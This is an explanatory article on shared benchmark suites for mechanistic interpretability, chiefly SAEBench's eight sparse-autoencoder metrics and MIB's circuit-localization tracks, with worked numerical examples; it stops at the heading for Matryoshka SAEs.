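# Shared benchmark suites for comparing mechanistic interpretability methods

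## What do these benchmarks compare, and why were they needed?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network computes by examining the numbers that pass through it as it runs and the connections that carry them. They have proposed many methods, but for years had no agreed way to tell which worked better. Two shared benchmark suites are meant to provide one by running every method on the same models and data under the same scoring rules. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of the sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal state into simpler pieces. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods for finding the parts of a network that carry out a task or hold a particular concept. Both suites use language models, networks that predict the next piece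 of a text.

### Activations and features

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call the running total at a token the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but carries information between layers. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the vector that the network produces at a given layer and token, in the residual stream or elsewhere.

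A single number in an activation is rarely interpretable on its own. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a small language model in which one neuron (one unit of a layer) responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is that the model represents features, meaning properties of the input, as directions in activation space, and that it has more features than dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions can have only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*, and a network can use those.

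In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in very small networks, which they trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network arranged all five as a pentagon. This arrangement, which they call superposition, causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, its neighbours look slightly active too. Interference does little harm if features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, but the idea became the main reason for building sparse autoencoders.

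### The sparse autoencoder and its trade-off

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In its basic form, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues set it out, it has two steps:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

Here $x$ is an activation from the language model. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix $W_E$, adds a constant vector $b_E$, and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of the result $h$ is the value of one latent, a unit of the SAE. Each latent has a direction, stored as a column of $W_D$. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by the latent's value, then adds these together with a constant vector $b_D$ to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. There are usually far more latents than dimensions in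 $x$. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 131,072 latents on the activations of 512 neurons, though they did most of their analysis on one with 4,096 latents. Researchers hope that each latent matches one feature.

Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make this quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all the latents' values multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. Researchers really want to keep L0 low, the average number of latents active on a token. The penalty uses the sum of the values instead because a count changes in jumps, and the usual training procedure requires a quantity that changes smoothly.

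The two terms conflict. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that a high penalty pushes more latents to zero, so the SAE loses information and reconstructs badly. With a low penalty it reconstructs well, but many latents are active at once and they become harder to interpret. With no penalty, the SAE could reproduce its input without separating anything. A single SAE is therefore one point on a curve, so researchers compare designs by training each at several sparsity levels and plotting reconstruction quality against L0. Up to 2024, most papers that proposed a better SAE used this plot as their main evidence.

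### Circuits, by way of Mary and John

An SAE describes the state of a network at one place. Other methods look for a circuit, which is a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out a given task. The standard example task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary".

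In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers, does this. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two names' raw scores, called the logit difference, was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. A simple procedure would produce this behaviour: list the names so far, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found that 26 attention heads, components that move information from one token to another, together do roughly this. They sorted the heads into seven classes. Some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has already appeared. Others use that signal to turn the attention of later heads away from "John", so the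 later heads attend to "Mary" and copy it into the output.

Researchers test such a circuit by interfering with the network. Ablation removes a component's contribution by overwriting its activation with a fixed value. Wang and colleagues found that zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on the average value being present, so they used averages over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. If the model still gives "Mary" the higher probability after they ablate everything outside the 26 heads, the circuit is faithful, meaning it reproduces the full model's behaviour.

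Activation patching is more selective. The researcher

1. runs the model on a counterfactual input, for instance the same sentence with "Mary gave an apple to" at the end, where the right answer is "John", and saves the activations;
2. runs the model on the original sentence, but overwrites the activation of one head with the saved one;
3. measures how far the output has moved from "Mary" towards "John", and repeats this for the other heads.

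A head that matters for the difference between the two sentences produces a large shift, while one that handles something they share, such as being in English, produces little or none.

This makes the choice of counterfactual important. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several for IOI. Swapping the giver and the recipient traces both the identity and the position of the indirect object. Putting in new names while keeping the grammar traces where the model represents the names themselves. Replacing the repeated name with a third one identifies the components that detect repetition.

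The direction of the patch also matters. Copying counterfactual activations into the original run shows which components are necessary for the right answer, while copying original activations into the counterfactual run shows which are sufficient to restore it. The two tests can identify different components. If either of two heads could do a job alone, disabling one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests necessity one head at a time will miss both. Wang and colleagues found something close to this in GPT-2 small, where backup heads copy the name only when the usual heads are disabled. Two careful researchers could therefore study the same sentence in the same model and find different circuits.

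### No answer key

Interpretability methods are hard to judge because nobody has a list of the features in a real language model, or a diagram of its circuits. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, point out that finding these unknown features is the reason for using sparse autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to guide their work and found none that satisfied them, so they read latents by hand, tracked how often latents fired, checked the reconstruction error, and tested on toy models whose features they had chosen themselves. Little has changed since. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, still describe the features of a trained network as usually unknown and say that estimates of them can be evaluated mostly indirectly.

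Without known correct answers to check against, most authors picked their own tests. Mueller and colleagues complain that new methods were compared with old ones through "ad hoc evaluations." Even faithfulness had no fixed meaning in the circuit literature. Some researchers used it to reward components that help the model do the task, others used it to reward any component with a measurable effect, including one that hurts performance, and some mixed the two. As a result, faithfulness scores from different papers were hard to compare.

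SAE research did have a common measure, the curve of reconstruction against sparsity, but this curve is a proxy metric, a score that is easy to compute and stands in for the quality people care about. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues give the extreme case of an SAE with infinitely many latents, exactly one of which is active on any token. It could assign a separate latent to every activation that ever occurs and reconstruct each one perfectly. Its reconstruction error would be zero and its L0 would be 1, close to the best possible pair of scores. It would still be useless, because it would amount to a lookup table. The latent for "Paris" in one sentence would be unrelated to the latent for "Paris" in the next, so the latents would not show what the two activations share.

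Real SAEs have finite width, but a milder version of the problem can arise in ordinary training, because a latent that merges two concepts can lower L0 without making either concept easier to see. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues conclude that a good curve is necessary but not sufficient. Other indirect scores also have flaws. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions had barely changed from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

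### Earlier common tests

Three groups built shared tests in 2024, each getting round the missing answer key in a different way.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used models trained on written records of chess and Othello games. The models are never given a board, but their activations encode its state, which the researchers know exactly. The coverage score measures how well the best latent detects each property in a catalogue, such as a knight on f3, and averages the results, with 1 as a perfect score. The best chess SAE reached 0.48, while a linear probe, a simple classifier trained with labels for each property, reached 0.98. Because the probe had the advantage of labels, the gap mainly indicates how much information the activations contained. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good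 on the older measures, sparsity and reconstruction, but the larger ones did better on the board-based scores. The test is limited to board games and to a catalogue of properties that people chose.

Makelov and colleagues used the IOI language task. They built a supervised dictionary for GPT-2 small from labels for who receives, who gives and whose name comes first, checked that it worked well, and compared SAEs with it. The SAEs contained interpretable latents for the task but were worse than the supervised dictionary at controlling the model, for example at making it act as if the sentence had contained a different name. The comparison was demanding, but it covered one task in one small model.

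Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) objected that researchers had tried new methods only on "one-off datasets", so they assembled 29 grammatical tasks in *CausalGym*. In one task, the model should predict "is" after "The author near the senators" and "are" after "The authors near the senators". Each of the seven methods they compared finds a direction in activation space. The test swaps the activation along that direction from one sentence to the other and measures how strongly the prediction flips. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains its direction to cause this flip, scored well above the other methods. But DAS can also force arbitrary outputs. After Arora and colleagues corrected for this with control tasks, its lead shrank, and a plain linear probe scored higher in every model from 160 million parameters upwards.

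### The two suites

Can, Karvonen and colleagues (2024) released the beta version of *SAEBench* on 11 December 2024, admitting that "we don't know how to measure how good an SAE is". The suite has eight evaluations, ranging from reconstruction to the removal of unwanted knowledge, instead of a single score. It also includes more than 200 SAEs trained for the purpose. These differ in design, dictionary size, sparsity and training time, with everything else held constant, so SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with other SAEs.

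MIB followed in April 2025 and covers a wider range of methods in two tracks. The circuit localization track compares methods that identify the components and connections most important for a task, and scores them by how well circuits of many sizes reproduce the model's behaviour. The causal variable localization track compares methods that re-express an activation in new coordinates to find one quantity in a hypothesised algorithm, such as the carry in addition. This track compares SAEs with quite different techniques, including DAS. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Mueller and colleagues fixed the counterfactual inputs for every example in advance, so entrants can no longer choose their own, and held back a private test set for the public leaderboards.

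## How does SAEBench score a sparse autoencoder?

Karvonen and colleagues chose widely differing tests for SAEBench because an SAE can be good at one job and poor at another. They also required that other researchers be able to add tests, that one script run everything, that a full run take no more than one or two hours per SAE, and that repeated runs give the same scores. The tests therefore use fairly small datasets, and software, rather than a researcher, picks the relevant latents.

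The eight metrics fall into four groups. Loss recovered measures reconstruction, and automated interpretability measures whether a latent has a meaning someone could put into words. Sparse probing and feature absorption cover concept detection, or how well single latents match known concepts. RAVEL, unlearning, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) cover disentanglement. Each of these four tests changes some latents and measures whether only the intended concept changes. Higher scores are better on all eight metrics. Karvonen and colleagues ran them mainly on Gemma-2-2B, a small 26-layer open model from Google, using SAEs for the residual stream at layer 12.

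### Loss recovered

An SAE hardly ever rebuilds an activation perfectly, and the errors may or may not matter to the language model. To find out, SAEBench puts the reconstruction in place of the original activation and lets the model carry on predicting text. It measures the damage with cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. The score compares three losses on the same text:

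$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the original model, $H^*$ is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is the loss when the activation is set to zero. The score is 1 if the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged and 0 if it raises the loss as much as zeroing the activation does.

If the unmodified model has a loss of 2.5, the SAE's reconstruction raises it to 2.7, and zeroing the activation raises it to 12.5, then the score is (2.7 − 12.5) / (2.5 − 12.5), or 0.98. A second SAE that increased the loss by twice as much, to 2.9, would still score 0.96. Because zeroing a whole activation does so much damage, most SAEs score well, and small differences near the top of the scale can matter.

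The text consists of 3,200 passages of 128 tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. SAEBench also measures L0, using 32,000 passages. Karvonen and colleagues include principal component analysis (PCA) as a baseline, a standard statistical method that describes data along perpendicular directions. PCA reconstructs every activation perfectly, but nearly all of its 2,304 components are active on every token.

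### Automated interpretability

Reading latents by hand, as Bricken and colleagues did, is slow. SAEBench gives the job to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and tests it on 1,000 latents that the software picks at random after excluding dead ones (latents that never activate). For each latent, the procedure is as follows:

1. The software collects passages in which the latent is active. Some are the passages with the strongest activations, and it draws others at random, favouring stronger activations. It highlights the tokens on which the latent is active, and the language model writes a short description of what they have in common.
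2. The software assembles 14 test passages without highlights and shuffles them. Two have the latent's strongest activations, two more come from a draw weighted by activation, and ten are random.
3. The language model reads the description and predicts which of the 14 passages activate the latent. The score is the share of correct predictions.

For instance, if the description is "words about sailing" and the model picks the four active passages plus a random one that mentions a boat but doesn't activate the latent, it classifies 13 of 14 passages correctly, for a score of 0.93. The weighted draws make the test harder because a latent's meaning can seem clear in its strongest examples and much vaguer in weaker ones.

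Even a language model that always answered "none of them" would score 10/14, or 0.71, because it would be right about all ten random passages, provided that none of those passages happens to activate the latent. Scores for real SAEs are not far above this. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran SAEBench several times on SAEs from Gemma Scope, a collection Google DeepMind published for its Gemma models. One with about 65,000 latents averaged 0.839.

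A high score means that a short description is enough to predict when a latent will activate. It doesn't show that the concept is important or that the language model uses it. For example, a latent that responds to only one word could get a perfect score.

### Sparse probing

Automated interpretability starts from a latent and looks for its concept. Sparse probing starts from a concept that people have already labelled, such as "this text is in French", and looks for its latent. The 35 tasks are all yes-or-no questions, which Karvonen and colleagues built from five datasets:

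- Bias in Bios, a set of short professional biographies (what is this person's job?)
- Amazon Reviews (what kind of product is this, and is the review positive?)
- Europarl, a set of European Parliament proceedings (which language is this?)
- GitHub (which programming language is this?)
- AG News (what is this article about?)

Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, all cut to 128 tokens. The software skips the first 150 characters of each GitHub file as a rough way to avoid licence notices that might reveal the answer.

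The software runs each text through the language model and the SAE, and averages each latent's value over the tokens of the text. It then compares each latent's average on texts with the concept to its average on texts without it, and keeps the *k* latents with the largest difference. It trains a logistic regression classifier on those *k* latents' averages alone and reports the classifier's accuracy on the test texts. SAEBench does this for *k* = 1, 2 and 5.

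Karvonen and colleagues concentrate on *k* = 1, because a concept is easiest to study when a single latent represents it. High accuracy at *k* = 1 means the SAE, which was trained without the labels, has a latent that closely tracks the concept. Chanin's 65,000-latent SAE scored 0.722 with one latent, 0.773 with two and 0.852 with five, so for many of these concepts one latent holds only part of the information. The same procedure on raw residual stream coordinates gives 0.65. Developers later added a second version, sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets instead of five and tunes the classifier more carefully.

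This test uses only the SAE's encoder. It can show that a latent is active when a concept is present, but not that the latent's direction is right or that changing the latent would affect the model.

### Feature absorption

A latent can also seem to track a feature but fail to activate on some tokens that have it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a clear case in a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. One latent seemed to mean "starts with S" and was active on most tokens that begin with the letter. It was not active on "short", even though the language model can spell the word. Instead, a latent that responds to variants of "short" was active.

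The "short" latent carried the missing information. Its direction pointed towards "starts with S" only about a fifth as much as the main latent's did, but the "short" latent activated about five times as strongly, so it added roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. When Chanin and colleagues ablated it, the model's preference for the letter S dropped sharply. When they removed the "starts with S" part of its direction and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared. They call this feature absorption, where a specific latent takes over part of a general one and the general latent stops activating on those inputs.

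The sparsity penalty causes feature absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation on the token "short" is their sum. An SAE with a separate latent for each direction must activate both with a value of 1, giving a penalty proportional to 2. If the "short" latent's direction instead points halfway between the two, that latent alone can reconstruct the activation with a value of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty falls from 2 to 1.41, and the reconstruction is exact in both cases. This works because "short" always starts with S. The same incentive exists wherever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal".

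Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy setting with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one clean latent for each. When feature 1 occurred only alongside feature 0, the latent for feature 0 did not activate if feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 learned the sum of both features' directions.

An SAE trained this way might have a "starts with S" latent that activates on 95% of tokens beginning with S but misses an arbitrary 5%. Someone who looked only at the tokens that activate it would not notice the misses. This matters most to anyone who wants to use a latent as a detector, for example of deceptive behaviour, because they could not predict which cases it would miss.

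SAEBench measures absorption using first letters, since the correct first letter of every token is known. The test tokens come from the model's vocabulary and contain only English letters. For each letter, the software trains a linear probe on the residual stream and treats the probe's direction $p$ as the true direction of the feature, such as "starts with S". It then uses sparse probing to find the main latents for the letter. There may be several, because an SAE can reasonably have separate latents for capital L and small l. The software adds another latent to the main set only if this raises the classifier's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, by more than 0.03.

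Each latent's contribution to the letter is its value $a_i$ multiplied by the overlap between its direction $d_i$ and the probe direction $p$. The absorption score for a token is the share that comes from latents outside the main set:

$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{i \in S_{\text{abs}}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in S_{\text{abs}}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p \;+\; \sum_{i \in S_{\text{main}}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}$$

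$S_{\text{main}}$ is the set of main latents and $S_{\text{abs}}$ is the set of absorbing latents. The metric excludes tokens that the probe misclassifies. For the remaining tokens, the formula applies if the main latents supply less of the letter's direction than the activation contains. Otherwise, the token scores 0.

Suppose the activation on "short" contains 9 units of the "starts with S" direction. The main latent has a value of 4 and an overlap of 0.5, so it supplies 2 units. The "short" latent has a value of 60 and an overlap of 0.1, so it supplies 6. The absorption score is 6 / (6 + 2), or 0.75. If five tokens in a hundred have this score, and the main latent supplies the full amount on the other 95, the average is 0.0375. SAEBench subtracts the average from 1 so that higher is better, and reports 0.96, even though the main latent is unreliable on one token in twenty.

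The original metric in *A is for Absorption* counted a token only if the main latents were completely inactive and ablating one other latent had a much larger effect than ablating any of the rest. Chanin and colleagues expected that rule to miss cases. It also failed after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will give its answer, so ablating latents at the original token has little effect. SAEBench's version works at any layer, gives partial credit, and can count absorption spread across several latents. In the published settings, any latent outside the main set with a positive contribution counts as absorbing, however small its overlap with the probe, so the score can include some incidental overlap as well as real absorption.

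### RAVEL

Unlike probing and absorption, which compare latents with labels, RAVEL (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models) changes the latents and tests how this affects the language model's output. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) designed it to test whether a method can separate several facts about the same thing. A model that reads "Paris" has to represent its country, continent and language. If an SAE has disentangled these, a researcher should be able to change one without changing the others.

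The standard example moves Paris to Japan. The software runs the model on a sentence about Paris and on another about Tokyo, and encodes the activations at the two city names with the SAE. It copies the values of selected latents from Tokyo to Paris, decodes the result and puts it back into the residual stream. The model then continues the sentence about Paris. If the selected latents hold the country and nothing else, two things should follow:

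- After "Paris is in the country of", the model now answers "Japan".
- After "People in Paris speak", it still answers "French".

The cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer changes to the new value. The isolation score is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes. The final disentanglement score is the mean of the two:

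$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation})$$

If Paris-style swaps change the country in 80 cases out of 100 (a cause score of 0.80) and the other attributes survive in 70 out of 100 (an isolation score of 0.70), the overall score is the average, 0.75. An SAE has shown some disentanglement only if it scores clearly above 0.5, because two useless strategies score about 0.5. Changing nothing gives a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1. Copying everything from Tokyo would, if it worked perfectly, change every attribute, giving a cause score of 1 and an isolation score near 0.

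SAEBench uses two of the original dataset's five kinds of entity: cities, with their country, continent and language, and Nobel laureates, with their country of birth, field and gender. It keeps the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model is most accurate, since altering a fact is uninformative if the model could not produce it correctly beforehand.

The result also depends on how the software selects latents. Huang and colleagues used a linear classifier. SAEBench instead trains a mask, following *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024). The mask is a set of switches, one per latent, that control which latents are copied. Training starts with soft switches and gradually forces each one on or off, rewarding both changing the target fact and leaving the others unchanged. SAEBench uses 7,000 examples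 to train the mask and another 3,000 to compute the score. The score therefore reflects roughly the best selection that training with labels can find, which may be better than what a person could find by browsing the latents.

Chanin's 65,000-latent SAE had a cause score of 0.676 and an isolation score of 0.736, which average 0.706. Karvonen and colleagues also trained a version of DAS as a skyline, a strong score to compare SAEs against, and it reached 0.87. A perfect 1 may be impossible for any method because some attributes determine others, as a city's country determines its continent. Huang and colleagues warn that a model may not store two such attributes separately.

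### Unlearning

The unlearning test measures how well a sparse autoencoder can be used to remove dangerous knowledge from a language model without removing anything else. It uses WMDP-bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and a method from *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024).

To find the relevant latents, the software counts how often each one is active on a "forget" set of biology texts and on a "retain" set from Wikipedia. It discards any latent that is active too often on the Wikipedia texts, then selects the 10 or 20 that are active most often on the biology texts. Whenever one of these latents is active, the software replaces its value with a large negative number.

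Setting the value to zero is not enough. Farrell and colleagues tried both zero and negative values on a latent that responds to text about natural selection and adaptation, using a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the latent at zero, the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99. As they lowered the value to around −20, the model switched to a wrong answer with an equally high probability, while its predictions on ordinary web text hardly got worse.

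A model can get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, so Farrell and colleagues kept only the questions that the unmodified model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the options. This left 172 of the 1,273 questions for the chat version of Gemma-2B, the older of their two models. SAEBench applies the same filter to the biology questions and to the questions it uses to check for side effects, which cover history, geography, computer science and human ageing and come from MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

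SAEBench tries 16 settings for each SAE, combining two cut-offs for the Wikipedia texts, two numbers of latents and four negative values from −25 to −200. It rejects every setting that brings accuracy on the retained MMLU questions to 0.99 or lower, and keeps the lowest biology accuracy among the rest. Suppose a harsh setting cuts biology accuracy to 0.30 and MMLU accuracy to 0.93, while a mild one cuts them to 0.80 and 0.995. SAEBench keeps the 0.80, because the harsh setting lowers MMLU accuracy too far. The lower the biology accuracy it keeps, the higher the SAE's unlearning score.

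The name "unlearning" overstates what this method does. It only alters activations while the model runs, so the knowledge is still in the weights, as Farrell and colleagues point out. The test also covers only one subject, because Gemma-2-2B did too badly on the other available unlearning datasets for a drop in accuracy to mean much.

### Spurious correlation removal

RAVEL and unlearning both push latents to new values, and a hard push on a few latents can change what the model does even if many others also carry the concept. Setting latents to zero is a stricter test, because the concept disappears only if the chosen set contains all the latents that carry it. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) built SCR and TPP on this idea in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. Both metrics measure the effect on a classifier that reads the SAE's output. They are fast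 because the language model does not have to produce any text, but they give no direct evidence about the model's own behaviour.

SCR automates SHIFT, a method by Marks and colleagues in which a person inspects the latents that a biased classifier relies on and removes the irrelevant ones. In the biographies dataset, for example, the software builds a training set in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. A linear classifier trained to tell professors from nurses on this set will pick up gender as well as profession, so it will do badly on a balanced set that also has female professors and male nurses.

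To repair the classifier, the software looks for the latents that represent gender. It trains a second probe to predict gender, with weights $P$, and gives each latent an attribution score:

$$I = (d \cdot P)\,(\bar{a}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{a}_{\text{neg}})$$

The first factor is the overlap between the latent's direction $d$ and the gender probe. The second is the difference between the latent's average value on texts about one gender and on texts about the other. A latent that is active equally often for men and women gets a score near zero, however well its direction lines up with the probe. The software sets the top latents to zero and tests the biased classifier again on the balanced set. The SCR score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves:

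$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy before ablation and $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy afterwards. $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a reference probe trained on unbiased data to predict profession.

Suppose the biased classifier's accuracy on the balanced set is 0.60 before ablation and 0.70 after, and the reference probe's is 0.95. The ablation gained 0.10 out of a possible 0.35, so the score is about 0.29. A perfect score of 1 would mean that removing the gender latents had raised the classifier's accuracy to the probe's 0.95. If the ablation also removed latents that help recognise professions, accuracy could fall to 0.55, and the score would be about −0.14.

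SAEBench repeats this for four pairs of professions, with gender as the unwanted signal, and for four pairs of product categories in the Amazon reviews, where the unwanted signal is whether the review is positive. It also varies how many latents it ablates, from 5 to 500. Karvonen and colleagues mainly report results for 20, reasoning that a person could realistically inspect that many.

The original SHIFT needs a person to judge whether a latent is relevant. In their concept-erasure paper, Karvonen and colleagues first used a language model to filter the latents instead, then found that scores with and without this filter correlated strongly (0.81). SAEBench omits the filter, which saves time and money.

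### Targeted probe perturbation

SCR needs data in which two labels can be made to coincide, which few datasets offer, but TPP works on any dataset that sorts texts into several classes. SAEBench uses five professions from the biographies and five product categories from the reviews. It trains one probe per class, finds the latents that matter most to each probe, sets one class's latents to zero at a time, and measures the accuracy of all the probes. If the SAE keeps the classes apart, zeroing the dentist latents should lower the dentist probe's accuracy without affecting the attorney probe's.

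The following made-up example has three professions.

| Probe | Before ablation | Accountant latents removed | Attorney latents removed | Dentist latents removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 0.90 | **0.70** | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Attorney | 0.90 | 0.86 | **0.75** | 0.89 |
| Dentist | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | **0.70** |

The bold figures show each probe after the loss of its own latents. These drops are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.20. The other six drops are 0.04, 0.01, 0.04, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.02. The TPP score is the difference, 0.18. In symbols, with $A_j$ for the accuracy of probe $j$ before ablation and $A_{i,j}$ for its accuracy once the latents of class $i$ are gone:

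$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

The formula in the SAEBench paper subtracts in the opposite order, $A_{i,j} - A_j$, which would give −0.18 here and make the best SAEs score lowest. This looks like a notation error, because the paper's text treats a high score as good and Chanin describes the metric as the drop on the target probe minus the average drop on the others.

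A TPP score can be low for two reasons. If a concept is spread across many latents and the ablation removes only some of them, the target probe's accuracy barely drops and both means are small. If the latents mix several concepts, both means are large and cancel out. The score therefore depends heavily on how many latents are removed. Chanin's 65,000-latent SAE scored 0.025 with 10 latents removed, 0.094 with 50 and 0.345 with 500, so TPP scores are comparable only when the same number is removed. Chanin has since advised researchers not to use TPP or SCR to evaluate SAEs.

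### Running the suite and reading the results

The full set of evaluations takes about 110 minutes on an NVIDIA RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, for an SAE with 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B. RAVEL takes 45 of those minutes, absorption 26, and TPP two. A one-time setup takes about another 152 minutes, during which the software stores activations and trains probes that it can reuse for other SAEs. The current package page, PyPI's *SAE Bench*, lists 115 minutes plus 177 of setup with sae-probes included.

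Other scores besides reconstruction also depend on L0. TPP, for example, tends to rise as more latents are active, so a new design with an L0 of 200 could outscore an old one with an L0 of 40 without being any better. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend running the tests at several sparsity levels, with L0 between 20 and 200, alongside comparable SAEs of an established design. With six sparsity levels, the evaluation takes about 11 hours on the same card, plus setup. Evaluating the baselines takes the same time again, unless the researcher reuses the SAEBench team's published results.

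SAEBench gives no overall score. Karvonen and colleagues argue that some people want readable latents from an SAE while others want accurate reconstruction, and that any set of weights would be arbitrary. The metrics also differ in scale and noise. In Chanin's results for two Gemma Scope SAEs, the one with 65,000 latents scored slightly higher than the one with 16,000 on automated interpretability (0.839 against 0.820) but lower on SCR with 10 latents removed (0.174 against 0.287). Averaging the two metrics would put the smaller SAE ahead, mostly because SCR scores vary over a wider range.

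## Which SAE designs did SAEBench favour?

SAEs are usually compared by how well they reconstruct at a given L0. By that measure, BatchTopK is the best of SAEBench's seven designs at low L0. But Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs, which reconstruct slightly worse, scored best on most of the tests that involve concepts.

### Six ways to limit active latents

The ReLU SAE is the basic form. Its sparsity penalty causes shrinkage because an SAE can lower the penalty by making every value too small. If the correct value is 1 and the penalty's weight λ is 1, squared error plus penalty is lowest at 0.5. Karvonen and colleagues trained their ReLU SAEs with a recipe from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), which multiplies each value in the penalty by the length of the latent's direction. Without a rule like this, an SAE could lower the penalty without using fewer latents, by shrinking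 its values and lengthening its directions to compensate.

A Gated SAE separately calculates whether each latent is active and how large its value should be. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) applied the sparsity penalty only to the on/off decision, so the penalty no longer shrinks the values. Their SAEs needed about half as many active latents as ReLU SAEs for similar reconstruction.

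JumpReLU SAEs give each latent its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it are unchanged. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) penalised the number of active latents directly. That number changes in jumps, so they estimated how a small shift in each threshold would affect the average loss and used that estimate in training.

P-annealing comes from Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), who also built the chess and Othello tests. It raises each latent's value to a power *p* before adding the values up for the penalty. Training starts at *p* = 1, the ordinary penalty, and ends at *p* = 0.2, where a value of 4 adds only about 1.3 times as much to the penalty as a value of 1, so the penalty is close to a count of active latents. Training that starts with a low *p* is more likely to get stuck in a poor solution.

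Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the sparsity penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, which lets the researcher choose L0 directly.

A TopK SAE uses the same number of latents, *k*, for every token, whether simple or complicated. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the limit to a whole batch of tokens instead. With 2,048 tokens and a *k* of 40, a BatchTopK SAE keeps the 81,920 largest values, wherever in the batch they occur. Some tokens ended up with a single active latent and others with more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so a token's active latents don't depend on the other tokens in its batch.

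### Matryoshka SAEs

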